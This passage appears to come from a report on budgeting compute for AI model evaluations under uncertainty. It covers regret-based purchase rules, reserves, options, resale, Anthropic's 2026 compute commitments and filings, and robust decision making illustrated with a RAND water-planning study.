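A buyer can also measure regret as a ratio to the lowest possible cost instead of in dollars. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, point out that a regret of $100 may be half of that cost in one situation, while $200 is only a tenth of it in another. If the invented developer applied their idea to its range, it would buy $7.9 million of capacity, which is $4.4 million less than under the ordinary regret rule with the same range and costs. Its total cost, including losses from any shortage, would be at most about 2.5 times the lowest possible cost. The ratio makes sense for comparing departments of different sizes, but a company that pays its losses from a fixed sum should care more about dollars.

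### When a wrong purchase could end the company

Suppose the developer has reserves *R* of $5 million to cover any excess. At a purchase of $12.3 million, the excess in the low case would cost $9.1 million, and the company would fail. To survive, it needs *o* · (*q* − *L*) to be no more than *R*, so

*q* ≤ *L* + *R*/*o*

The developer can commit to at most $8.2 million of capacity. If it commits to that much and the high case occurs, it will be short by $7.1 million of capacity and lose $21.3 million, more than twice what it would lose with the larger purchase. It accepts this risk because it can't afford the loss that the larger purchase would cause in the low case.

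The average-cost argument doesn't apply here because it relies on good years making up for bad ones, and a developer that fails in its second year gets no benefit from purchases that would have paid off in its fourth. If the low case has an independent 20 per cent chance each year, a developer that always commits to so much capacity that it would fail in the low case has about a one in three chance of lasting five years. This is Knight's exception for decisions that put a whole fortune at stake.

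An average could reasonably count the value of the company itself among the costs of excess, but *o* would then jump when the reserves run out, and the simple formula assumes a constant *o*. Another approach is to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) analyses buyers who do this and proves that the demand pattern most harmful to them has only two possible values. This gives some support to checking a purchase against a low case and a high case before working through the cases in between. Extra weight doesn't guarantee that the company survives. The limit does if *L* is right, but if the need were only $2.3 million, a purchase of $8.2 million would leave an excess of $5.9 million and still exhaust the reserves.

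Shortages can also use up the reserves. If the developer had to pay for them in cash, it would need *q* to be at least *H* − *R*/*u*, or $13.6 million, but it can't buy more than $8.2 million. No purchase is safe in both cases unless the reserves are at least $9.1 million, the regret that remains after balancing the two ends. A company with smaller reserves has to raise money, find a cheaper way to test, or sign a different kind of contract.

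### Reserving, renting and reselling

Cloud providers usually offer *reserved* capacity, which a customer must pay for throughout a fixed term, and *on-demand* capacity, which a customer rents by the hour when it is available. If the hypothetical developer could always rent on demand for 50 per cent more than the reserved price, each missing unit would cost it only an extra $0.5 million, and it would commit to $7.2 million. If the on-demand price then rose by a further 48 per cent, it should have committed to $9.8 million. If it found no capacity to rent, it should have committed to the original $12.3 million.

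Renters faced both difficulties in 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported in April that renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour, up 48 per cent from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had raised its prices by more than 20 per cent and begun asking smaller customers to sign for at least three years instead of one. In the month to 7 September, the rent for Nvidia's older H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026).

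A buyer who reacted by signing a long lease in October could have regretted it within weeks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* cites one executive who estimated that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent. Hourly rents fell much less, by 8.8 per cent for the B200 chip between 8 and 24 November.

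Owning chips protects a company from changes in rental prices. The New Indian Express article *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* gives the example of CloudPe, an Indian cloud provider that bought much of its chip inventory before prices rose. According to the same article, buying makes sense for companies that use their chips constantly, but evaluation teams need most of theirs in short bursts.

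Resale would lower *o*, to 0.5 if the developer could resell excess capacity for half its price. The regret rule would then give $13.6 million, and the survival limit would rise from $8.2 million to $13.2 million. But if slow progress leaves every developer with spare capacity, resale prices will be low exactly when this one needs the money. Suppose it buys $13.2 million, the low case occurs and resale prices have fallen by 40 per cent. It gets back 30 per cent of the price instead of 50, loses $7 million on its $10 million excess, and fails. The developer should therefore calculate the survival limit using the resale price it could expect in a glut.

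The November reports show what such a market might look like. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy, according to NOWnews. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers. But the evidence of a general glut is mixed. *周末鬼故事多一則？*, from 聯合新聞網, cites TechCrunch's finding that rental price indices had stayed fairly stable, which may mean that the wrong companies held the chips rather than that there were too many. Those indices rely mostly on data from smaller cloud companies, so they are weak evidence about the largest providers.

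A right to cancel is safer than resale because it doesn't depend on finding a buyer. SpaceX's contracts with AI companies let customers cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to NOWnews. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had handed back chips by the end of November. If the invented developer could give notice on the first day of the year, it would lose about a quarter of the price of its excess capacity. With *o* at 0.25, it could book $14.4 million of capacity and lose at most $2.8 million in the low case. A supplier that accepts such terms takes on the risk of a glut, and will presumably charge for it when chips are scarce.

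### When an option is worth its fee

Suppose a supplier offers options at $0.2 million per unit, and the developer still pays the usual $1 million for each unit it uses. The developer could commit to $3.2 million and buy options on the remaining $12.1 million for a fee of $2.4 million. Its regret would be $2.4 million whatever the need turned out to be, compared with up to $9.1 million under the best plain commitment, and it could pay the fee out of its $5 million reserves.

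For a single unit with a probability *p* of being needed, the expected costs in millions are:

- 1 with a commitment
- 0.2 + *p* with an option
- 4*p* with neither, because a missing unit delays the release at a cost of $4 million

The option is cheapest when *p* is between about 7 and 80 per cent. At lower values it is cheaper to risk a shortage, and at higher values it is cheaper to commit. The developer will almost certainly need the first $3.2 million, so an option is best suited to the middle and upper part of the spending range.

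This assumes that the supplier delivers. If it delivered nothing in the high case, the developer would be $12.1 million short and its regret would be $38.7 million, far more than if it had not used options. To do as well in that case as with the plain commitment of $12.3 million, the developer must receive at least 82 per cent of the capacity it calls for. Chen and Xie study a related problem, in which only an unpredictable share of an order arrives.

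Suppliers can charge a low fee for an option because they rent the chips to other customers in the meantime, or sell several options on the same chips. If a supplier with $30 million of spare capacity sells each of five developers an option on $12.1 million of it, it can fully supply any two of them. That would be safe if the developers' needs were unrelated, but a jump in what models can do will lengthen everyone's tests at the same time, and all five may exercise their options in the same month. Each would then get about half of what it asked for, and the invented developer's regret would be about $21 million. In the spring of 2026, a surge in demand for AI agents affected the whole industry, and The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes outages and new usage limits at several companies.

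The developer can demand that the supplier keep particular machines idle, but the fee will then approach the full rental price. Compensation for late delivery would help the developer's finances but wouldn't get the tests done. The developer would do better to ask who else holds options on the same chips, and to prefer a supplier whose other customers are unlikely to need them at the same time.

### Capacity that can change jobs

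If evaluations need more capacity than planned, the invented developer has the option to borrow from the 9,900 chips it hasn't reserved for them, without depending on an outside supplier. Borrowing costs it whatever those chips would otherwise have earned. Chips bought for evaluation can also be used for other work if the tests turn out to be short. If training could use the excess at 80 per cent of its value, *o* would fall to 0.2 and the regret rule would give $14.5 million.

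Companies do move capacity in this way. OpenAI closed its Sora video app partly to free computing power for coding and business products, according to The Decoder. But closing a product to serve more profitable customers is an easier decision than delaying a customer's request so that evaluators can run a longer test. Borrowing capacity is also hardest just before a release, when evaluators need it most. Movable capacity is therefore much more useful if the company has agreed in advance who gets priority, for instance by giving evaluators a fixed number of chips for four weeks before each release.

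Testers are harder to reassign than chips. An engineer who maintains the servers can't necessarily replace a security specialist on a 100-hour task. Human baselines also make up almost half of the developer's bill. A developer should therefore commit to testers early, even if it has plenty of chips that it can reassign.

### Who pays when tests fall short

The value of 3 for *u* is based on a delayed release, the easiest result of a shortage to price because the developer bears most of the cost. A developer under pressure may instead release on time after less thorough testing, with fewer attempts per task or a whole category of danger left out. It may then lose little itself, while customers and the public carry more of the risk that it has missed something.

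Suppose each missing unit of testing costs the developer a net $0.33 million but causes $19 million in expected harm to everyone, including the developer. Under its regret rule, the developer would spend $6.2 million. If the rule used society's costs instead, the developer would spend $14.7 million. The developer could therefore apply the rule correctly and still buy less than half of what the public would want.

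Developers are likely to commit less capacity to testing than would be best for society, for several reasons. A company can't pay for more damage than its assets cover, so its owners lose the same amount whether a disaster does damage equal to the company's value or ten times that. Other developers and governments benefit from learning about a new danger, but they don't pay for the test that found it. Timing also discourages spending, because the cost of idle chips appears in this year's accounts, while a missed danger may emerge long after release and be hard to trace to a test that nobody ran.

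The gap isn't inevitable. A developer that sells to banks or hospitals could lose many customers after one serious incident, so it has good commercial reasons to test thoroughly. If a shortage delays a release, the private cost may even be higher than the social cost, because the developer loses sales while customers can use a rival's model. A rule against releasing a model without adequate tests therefore raises the developer's own *u*, because a shortage then leads to a delay instead of a thinner test. The EU Code could have this effect if the AI Office enforces the Code's requirements on staffing and testing time.

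Both the developer and a regulator would find it hard to estimate *u* from past budgets, because those budgets don't show how much demand went unmet. A shop that sells out knows how many copies it sold but not how many people wanted one. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) proves that if a buyer's largest past order was smaller than the ideal one, even unlimited sales records can't guarantee finding the ideal order. Similarly, if an evaluation team has 100 chips and uses all of them, its usage records don't show how many more it needed. The team can recover some of this information by listing every test it shortened, postponed or dropped for lack of capacity, along with the chips and hours each would have taken.

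## How AI developers have planned compute in practice

Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so it faces the invented developer's problem on a far larger scale. Its executives have explained in interviews how they decide what to buy, and the documents it filed in late 2026 before a planned public share offering show what they bought. The filings are better evidence of how well the method worked, because the interviews give only Anthropic's own account of it.

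### A trillion dollars of compute

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the danger of buying too much compute in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in both 2024 and 2025, and was running at about $10 billion a year when 2026 began. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order the compute to support $1 trillion in revenue well before earning it. Amodei said that compute would cost $1 trillion a year for five years, and that if revenue came to $800 billion instead, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

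A small forecasting error would be enough to cause this. Revenue would reach $800 billion if it grew 8.9-fold a year instead of tenfold, which means doubling every 3.8 months instead of every 3.6.

However, the company fails at $800 billion of revenue only because the example has it spend all of its forecast revenue on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei describes a simplified AI business in which $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, with half the compute serving customers and half training new models. At that ratio, a company that forecasts $1 trillion of revenue needs about $667 billion of compute. The table ignores all other costs.

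| What happens by the end of 2027 | Yearly revenue | Left after $1 trillion of compute | Left after $667 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth a year | $1,000 billion | 0 | $333 billion |
| 8.9-fold growth a year | $800 billion | −$200 billion | $133 billion |
| Fivefold growth a year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$417 billion |
| Tenfold growth, one year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$567 billion |

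With the smaller purchase, the company survives the shortfall to $800 billion but not the two larger shortfalls. Amodei also mentions the larger two, and they make a better case for caution because nobody forecasting two years ahead can rule out a one-year delay.

### Fast models and slow customers

Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of a model with the abilities of a Nobel prizewinner, would exist within one to three years. Their work would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argued that a company expecting such models should want as much compute as it could get.

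Amodei replied that he was much surer of when models would be able to do the work than of when customers would pay for it. A large company has to get any new tool through legal, security and compliance checks, and then persuade its staff to change how they work. He thought the trillions in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or possibly by as many as five, and the developer would have to keep paying for its data centres in the meantime.

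Patel wasn't convinced that adoption would be slow, because an AI system can read a company's files in minutes and employers already accept the much greater trouble of recruiting people. He added that a developer with such systems could use them for its own research without waiting for customers. Amodei answered that research brings diminishing returns, so spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would gain the company relatively little and might bankrupt it. Patel said the gain would be larger if a competitor was spending $1 trillion.

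Slow adoption explains how a developer can expect powerful AI soon and still buy compute cautiously, because better research brings in no revenue to pay suppliers until customers buy the resulting model. On this reasoning, the compute budget depends mainly on a revenue forecast. A planner who knew exactly how fast METR's time horizons would grow would still not know how much capacity to order for customers.

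Amodei does not think the industry as a whole is being cautious either. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that rate, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. If customers take five years to adopt the technology, at least one company will have bought far too much capacity.

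### The cone of uncertainty

On a May 2026 episode of the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described how the company plans compute. He calls the spread of possible futures a "cone of uncertainty", because small differences in weekly growth compound into very different results. For example, a business growing 4.5 per cent a week will be about 10 times as large after a year and 97 times after two. At 5.5 per cent, it will be about 16 times as large after a year and 262 times after two.

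According to a machine transcript of the episode, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao's team builds an estimate of demand from its parts. It then looks at scenarios from different points in the cone, one to two years ahead, and works backwards to what Anthropic would have to buy now. Rao considers point estimates very hard to make in this business. He also rejects the usual quarterly forecast because something true a month ago may no longer be, and he revises his view whenever that happens.

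Anthropic needs compute to develop models, serve customers and run the models its own employees use. Rao says the company won't let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. Teams argue for a share of the rest by explaining how they would use it and what return they expect.

Anthropic also tries to make a wrong purchase less costly. It uses three families of chips, Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and can run all three kinds of work on any of them. Writing the software for this took several years. If customers need less than expected, Anthropic can use the spare chips for training, which lowers the cost of excess capacity, as it did for the invented developer. Moving chips to training doesn't help if the company can no longer afford the total cost of its compute.

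Rao says that Anthropic builds flexibility into its contracts too, but most of its spending is hard to cancel. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80 per cent of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Most of Anthropic's flexibility therefore comes from choosing how to use its chips rather than from being able to give them up.

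### The forecast meets 2026

Rao says that Anthropic's run-rate revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei put the quarter's growth at about 80-fold on an annualised basis, which is roughly what tripling every quarter would produce over a year. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth. If it booked that quarter's capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it did so when its run-rate revenue was around $1 billion or $2 billion.

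Anthropic limited customers' usage and looked for more chips. In April it agreed to buy up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and signed a deal for Google's TPUs starting in 2027. In May it rented chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. By October, further agreements had raised this to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

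Growth then slowed sharply. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to figures in Tom's Hardware and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Revenue would grow 36-fold in a year at the pace of the first increase, but less than fivefold at the pace of the second. A planner who extended either trend could have bought enough compute to ruin the company, or far too little. Even after the slowdown, third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. A company that started the year at an annual rate of $9 billion and grew tenfold a year would have reached only about $38 billion by the middle of that quarter.

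Demand again exceeded capacity in the third quarter, and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to the short-term compute, but Hindustan Times reports that the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

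The shortage still made Anthropic's compute less profitable. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the increase in compute and infrastructure costs over nine months, which implies a third-quarter bill of about $9.8 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to roughly $1.70, still far above the $0.40 of early 2025. Amodei told Patel that AI companies make profits when they have underestimated demand and losses when they have overestimated it, because they buy the data centres first. On that view, Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter partly because it had bought too little compute.

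Anthropic could have bought too little because its range of outcomes was too narrow or because it chose to stay below the top of that range, and there is some evidence for both. Amodei said in February that the company's purchases would cover "pretty strong upside worlds" but not the full tenfold growth. Fortune (2026) also quotes him as saying, in December 2025, that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. Anthropic had therefore accepted the risk of a shortage before the surge. Rao, however, said that it aims towards the top end of the possible outcomes. If both men were describing the same purchases, the top of Anthropic's range can't have been far above tenfold growth. The company had grown tenfold in each of the previous two years, so that range would have been too narrow. But they may have been describing different purchases, and only the original scenarios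 could settle the question.

Buying too little compute was probably a less harmful mistake than buying too much. Anthropic had to rent expensive short-term chips and frustrated its customers, but buying far too much could have put it out of business. Its recovery, however, depended on SpaceX having chips to rent out and on Anthropic having enough cash to rent them. We also can't tell from a year of very fast growth whether Anthropic's caution would be enough to protect it in a slump.

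### One company, several totals

Comparing developers' plans is difficult because published totals count different things. Reports published within a six-week period put Anthropic's future compute spending at anywhere from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* gives a total close to the one Reuters had reported in September. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* breaks the total into $417 billion in agreements and $125 billion to $150 billion in additional capacity for 2028 to 2031. Tom's Hardware arrived at $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up the deals named in the filing, a sum that mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates.

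Anthropic's first amended filing, on 2 November, gave a total of $895.4 billion, but this left out the additional capacity that both October totals had included. The next amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of the apparent near-doubling of Anthropic's plans in the autumn's headlines came from counting differently, although the company did sign new contracts during 2026.

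Reported totals for OpenAI's compute plans through 2030 include $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion. If all three count the same things over the same years, the plans have changed by as much as $256 billion, or 43 per cent of the lowest total. But the plans may hardly have changed if one total counts signed contracts and another counts hoped-for capacity. A total is useful for judging a forecast only if it comes with a date, the period it covers and a statement of what the company must pay.

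### Who pays if demand falls short

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in compute. Suppliers and lenders will pay for much of the construction before developers have the revenue. Each contract's terms determine who loses money if that revenue never arrives. The table uses the terms that Tom's Hardware found in Anthropic's first public filing.

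| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave | Who carries most of the risk of weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | Only after a default | Anthropic |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract | Anthropic, which owes the minimum regardless of use |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract | Anthropic, which owes the minimum regardless of use |
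| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets | Anthropic, but only for capacity it has accepted |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceX, after the initial periods |

The SpaceX agreements make up about 15 per cent of the Tom's Hardware total. Either company can cancel them on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can end them if compute is plentiful, but in a shortage it may lose the chips or have to pay more for them.

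Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's contracts with suppliers last for years, but its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic can meet its obligations for now. It owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the start of that period. EconoTimes' figures imply that it then has to pay an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, or 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its revenue would therefore have to grow much more, especially because it must also pay for staff and the capacity that the total leaves out, but by far less than the hundredfold growth in Amodei's example.

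A promise to pay regardless of use protects a supplier only while the developer has money. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would be left with unpaid bills and chips to rent out again, probably in an oversupplied market. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that Google and Amazon own shares in the company. If demand collapsed, those two would lose both a large customer and much of their investment. Microsoft is similarly exposed to OpenAI. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

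Borrowing spreads the risk further. A separate company can borrow money to buy chips and lease them to a developer, so the company owes the debt instead of the developer. If the developer stopped making lease payments, the lenders would have to recover their money mainly from the chips.

This kind of finance also makes the developer's compute supply depend on whether its suppliers can borrow. The Standard reports that Anthropic warned investors it might not get all the capacity it had contracted for if its partners couldn't raise the money to buy chips. A developer could therefore run short of compute even if it had forecast its needs correctly and signed contracts to meet them.

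New shareholders would take on some of the risk as well. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which is most of what Anthropic owes suppliers in the first year. Shareholders, unlike suppliers, have no right to a fixed payment, so the money would help Anthropic withstand a bad forecast.

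### Evaluation's share of the compute

These accounts are much less informative about evaluation. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers, and at least 66 per cent on training, research and internal use. Its breakdown has no separate line for evaluation. The published figures would be consistent with Anthropic using 1 per cent of its compute for evaluation, the share the invented developer reserves, or a tenth of that. The cost would have been about $90 million in the first case and about $9 million in the second.

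Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource that all its work shares, and doesn't disclose how it splits that compute between training, research and serving customers. The split matters most when demand is higher than expected. Amodei told Patel that strong demand leaves less compute for research, and Rao described a minimum allocation only for model development. If evaluation counts as model development, that minimum protects it from customer demand, but evaluators still have to compete with the teams that train models. If it doesn't, they have to compete with customers too.

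Guaranteeing compute for evaluators would usually take little capacity from customers. Suppose the invented developer sets aside 5,000 of its 10,000 chips for model development and customers want all the rest. Reserving 100 chips for evaluation would leave customers with 4,900, a cut of 2 per cent. But if evaluators needed 1,000 chips for the four weeks before a release, customers would lose 20 per cent of their capacity during those weeks. A company could therefore cut evaluation back just before a release, when evaluators need the most chips, and still publish a yearly average that makes evaluation look protected.

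Zvi reports that Anthropic still intends to accept embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations and work inside the company. They would be well placed to learn how Anthropic divides its compute, but access to a model is of limited use without enough chips to test it. To judge whether the evaluators had enough, someone outside the company would need to know how many chip-hours Anthropic planned for testing each model, how many the evaluators received before the model's release, and which tests they dropped.

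## Robust decision making: testing plans against many futures

A company that works backwards from several possible futures, as Anthropic's finance team does, arrives at a different purchase for each and still has to choose one. Robust decision making (RDM), which RAND researchers developed from the 1990s onwards, starts instead with a plan the company is already considering. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They hope to find a *robust plan*, which performs acceptably across many futures even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

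Robust decision making reverses the order of predict-then-act. Colleagues who disagree about how fast AI will improve don't have to agree first, because they can test each plan at every rate that any of them believes in. They may find that they all prefer the same plan, or that their disagreement matters only in a few unusual cases.

### How the method works

The people making the decision begin by listing four things, which analysts label X, L, R and M.

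| Part of the problem | What it covers | Examples for the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | What the planner can't control | Growth of the time horizon; chip prices; late delivery |
| Levers (L) | What the planner can choose | Firm purchases; options; number of testers |
| Relationships (R) | How choices and uncertainties produce results | The formula that turns task length into a bill |
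| Measures (M) | How the planner will judge the results | Regret; weeks of delay; tests dropped |

The next step is to propose plans, such as last year's budget, a department's request, or the best purchase for a particular forecast. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each plan performs in each future, and they keep all the results.

The model only has to calculate what follows from each set of assumptions, not predict which future will happen. But if a relationship in the model is wrong, the error will affect every run, and running the model 10,000 times won't reveal it. Where people disagree about a relationship, analysts can run the model with each version. The invented developer could do this with its two engineers' rival theories of what makes AI models more capable.

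Analysts next look for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails. They revise the plan to address those failures, test the new version, and compare the plans' tradeoffs. If no plan does well enough, they may have to start over and look for levers they left out.

### A water plan in 4,848 futures

The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California sells water to 26 local agencies, which together serve about 19 million customers. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes an analysis, completed in early 2020, of the district's 2015 plan. The researchers combined 101 possible climates with 4 projections of housing and water use, 3 assumptions about groundwater, 2 sets of conditions for pumping water from a river delta in the north of the state, and the success or failure of the WaterFix, a project to improve supplies from that delta:

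101 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,848 futures

In each future, the model calculated the region's water balance under 91 weather conditions based on the historical record. The researchers counted the plan as failing if shortages of more than 10,000 acre-feet (about 12 million cubic metres) would occur more than 10 per cent of the time by 2035. They began with the 2,424 futures in which the WaterFix succeeded. The plan failed in 565 of them, or 23 per cent.

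A list of 565 failures doesn't help a planner much, so the researchers looked for what the failures had in common, a step called *scenario discovery*. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* that this method defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a policy misses its goals. Elsewhere in this subject, "scenario" usually means a single future, so "failure condition" is a clearer name for the result.

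The researchers used an algorithm called PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. Imagine each future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertainty. PRIM works as follows:

1. It draws a box around all the points.
2. It tries cutting a thin slice, often about 5 per cent of the points, from each side of the box.
3. It makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures inside.
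4. It repeats the cuts until the box becomes too small to be useful.

The algorithm is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time, which limits the damage from one bad cut. The analyst then chooses one of the boxes it produced along the way. A box's coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it (unrelated to the coverage of a forecast range), and its density is the share of futures inside it that are failures. A small box may contain almost nothing but failures yet miss most of them, while a larger one captures more failures but also includes futures in which the plan works. The analyst can then remove the points in the chosen box and run PRIM again to find another failure condition.

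The water study ended with three conditions:

- **High growth in demand.** The plan failed in 58 per cent of these futures, and survived only where precipitation increased in all the regions that supply the district.
- **Moderate growth with a warmer, drier climate.** The plan failed in 65 per cent of futures in which local precipitation fell by more than 1.7 per cent and temperatures rose by more than about 2.5 degrees Fahrenheit, unless the other supply regions became much wetter.
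- **Low growth with a severe loss of precipitation.** Local precipitation had to fall by more than 22 per cent, and precipitation in the northern supply region by more than 11.9 per cent.

High growth was one of four groups of 606 futures each, so it accounted for about 350 of the 565 failures. More than half of the remaining failures met the second condition. RAND considers this condition the most interesting because moderate growth is more likely and only a slight change in climate would put the plan at risk.

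The plan did much worse in the futures without the WaterFix. Those futures, which made up half of the analysis, became the relevant ones when the project's sponsors later withdrew their permit application. A planner working from a single best estimate could easily have left them out.

The study didn't compare the district's plan with any alternative, so it shows where the plan is weak but not whether another would do better. Groves (2008), by contrast, tested another Californian agency's 2005 plan alongside nine strategies that would adapt over time. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) found that more efficient water use and larger reservoirs would reduce some of the weaknesses in a smaller agency's plan. That study needed only a little over 50 futures, so the method doesn't always require thousands.

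In an early climate study, the RAND researchers Robalino and Lempert compared four plans across 1,611 futures: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. The combination did best otherwise, and its regret was fairly small even where the tax alone was better. They then had a computer search the uncertainties they hadn't yet examined for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and it found none.

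### Four plans for the invented developer

As before, the hypothetical developer will need $3.2 million, $7.1 million or $15.3 million of evaluation capacity. Each $1 million of capacity costs it $1 million if it is excess and $3 million if it is missing. The developer is considering three firm purchases, including the $12.3 million it calculated using the regret rule.

The fourth plan is to buy $5 million of capacity and an option on another $10.3 million. This supplier charges $1.03 million for the option, or $0.1 million per unit. That is half the price in the earlier example, because the developer has to exercise the option well before it needs the capacity. The table gives each plan's regret in millions of dollars.

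| Plan | Need is $3.2 million | Need is $7.1 million | Need is $15.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $7.1 million | 3.9 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Buy $12.3 million | 9.1 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Buy $15.3 million | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Buy $5 million plus the option | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same, if the developer calls the option too late | 2.8 | 7.3 | 31.9 |

The option looks like an easy choice except in the last row, where the need is high and the extra capacity doesn't arrive in time. In that case, the developer is short by $10.3 million of capacity and has also paid the fee.

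Here the failure is obvious because someone thought to add the row. To see how scenario discovery would find it, suppose the developer also doubts its cost figures. It tests the option plan with a missing unit costing $1 million, $3 million or $5 million, and an excess unit costing $0.5 million or $1 million. With three possible needs, and the option either on time or late, that makes 36 futures. The developer counts a regret of more than $10 million as a failure, and the plan fails in 8 of the 36. PRIM would narrow the box like this:

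| Futures left in the box | Number | Share that fail | Share of all failures captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 22% | 100% |
| Option late | 18 | 44% | 100% |
| Option late, need at least $7.1 million | 12 | 67% | 100% |
| Option late, need $15.3 million | 6 | 100% | 75% |

The cuts are large because each uncertainty has only two or three values. The last box describes the main danger exactly, but it misses two failures in which the need is $7.1 million and each missing unit costs $5 million. An analyst who wants a simple warning would choose the last box, and one who must avoid missing a failure would choose the box before it.

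The description does not include the cost of an excess unit, so for this plan the developer's staff can stop arguing about resale prices and find out how reliable the supplier is instead. They could have noticed this by reading a list of the 36 futures, but they would need the algorithm if there were 30 uncertainties and thousands of futures.

Calling the option earlier is a more promising remedy than buying more capacity outright and relying less on the option. To keep its regret below $10 million when the option is late, the developer would have to buy about $12.1 million of capacity outright, which would raise its regret in the low case from $2.8 million to $9.2 million. That is well above the $8.2 million that its reserves allow, and hardly better than the plain purchase of $12.3 million.

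### Several meanings of "robust"

A planner can't choose the most robust plan without deciding how to measure robustness. The oldest measures come from decision theory:

- *Maximin* picks the plan with the best worst case. When the results are costs, that means the lowest maximum cost.
- *Minimax regret* picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.
- *Satisficing* sets a standard that counts as good enough and picks the plan that meets it in the most futures.

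RDM analysts often use satisficing, because a plan that does badly in one very strange future can still score well. The next table applies the measures to the developer's four plans, assuming the option arrives on time. Total cost is the price of the capacity plus any losses from a shortage.

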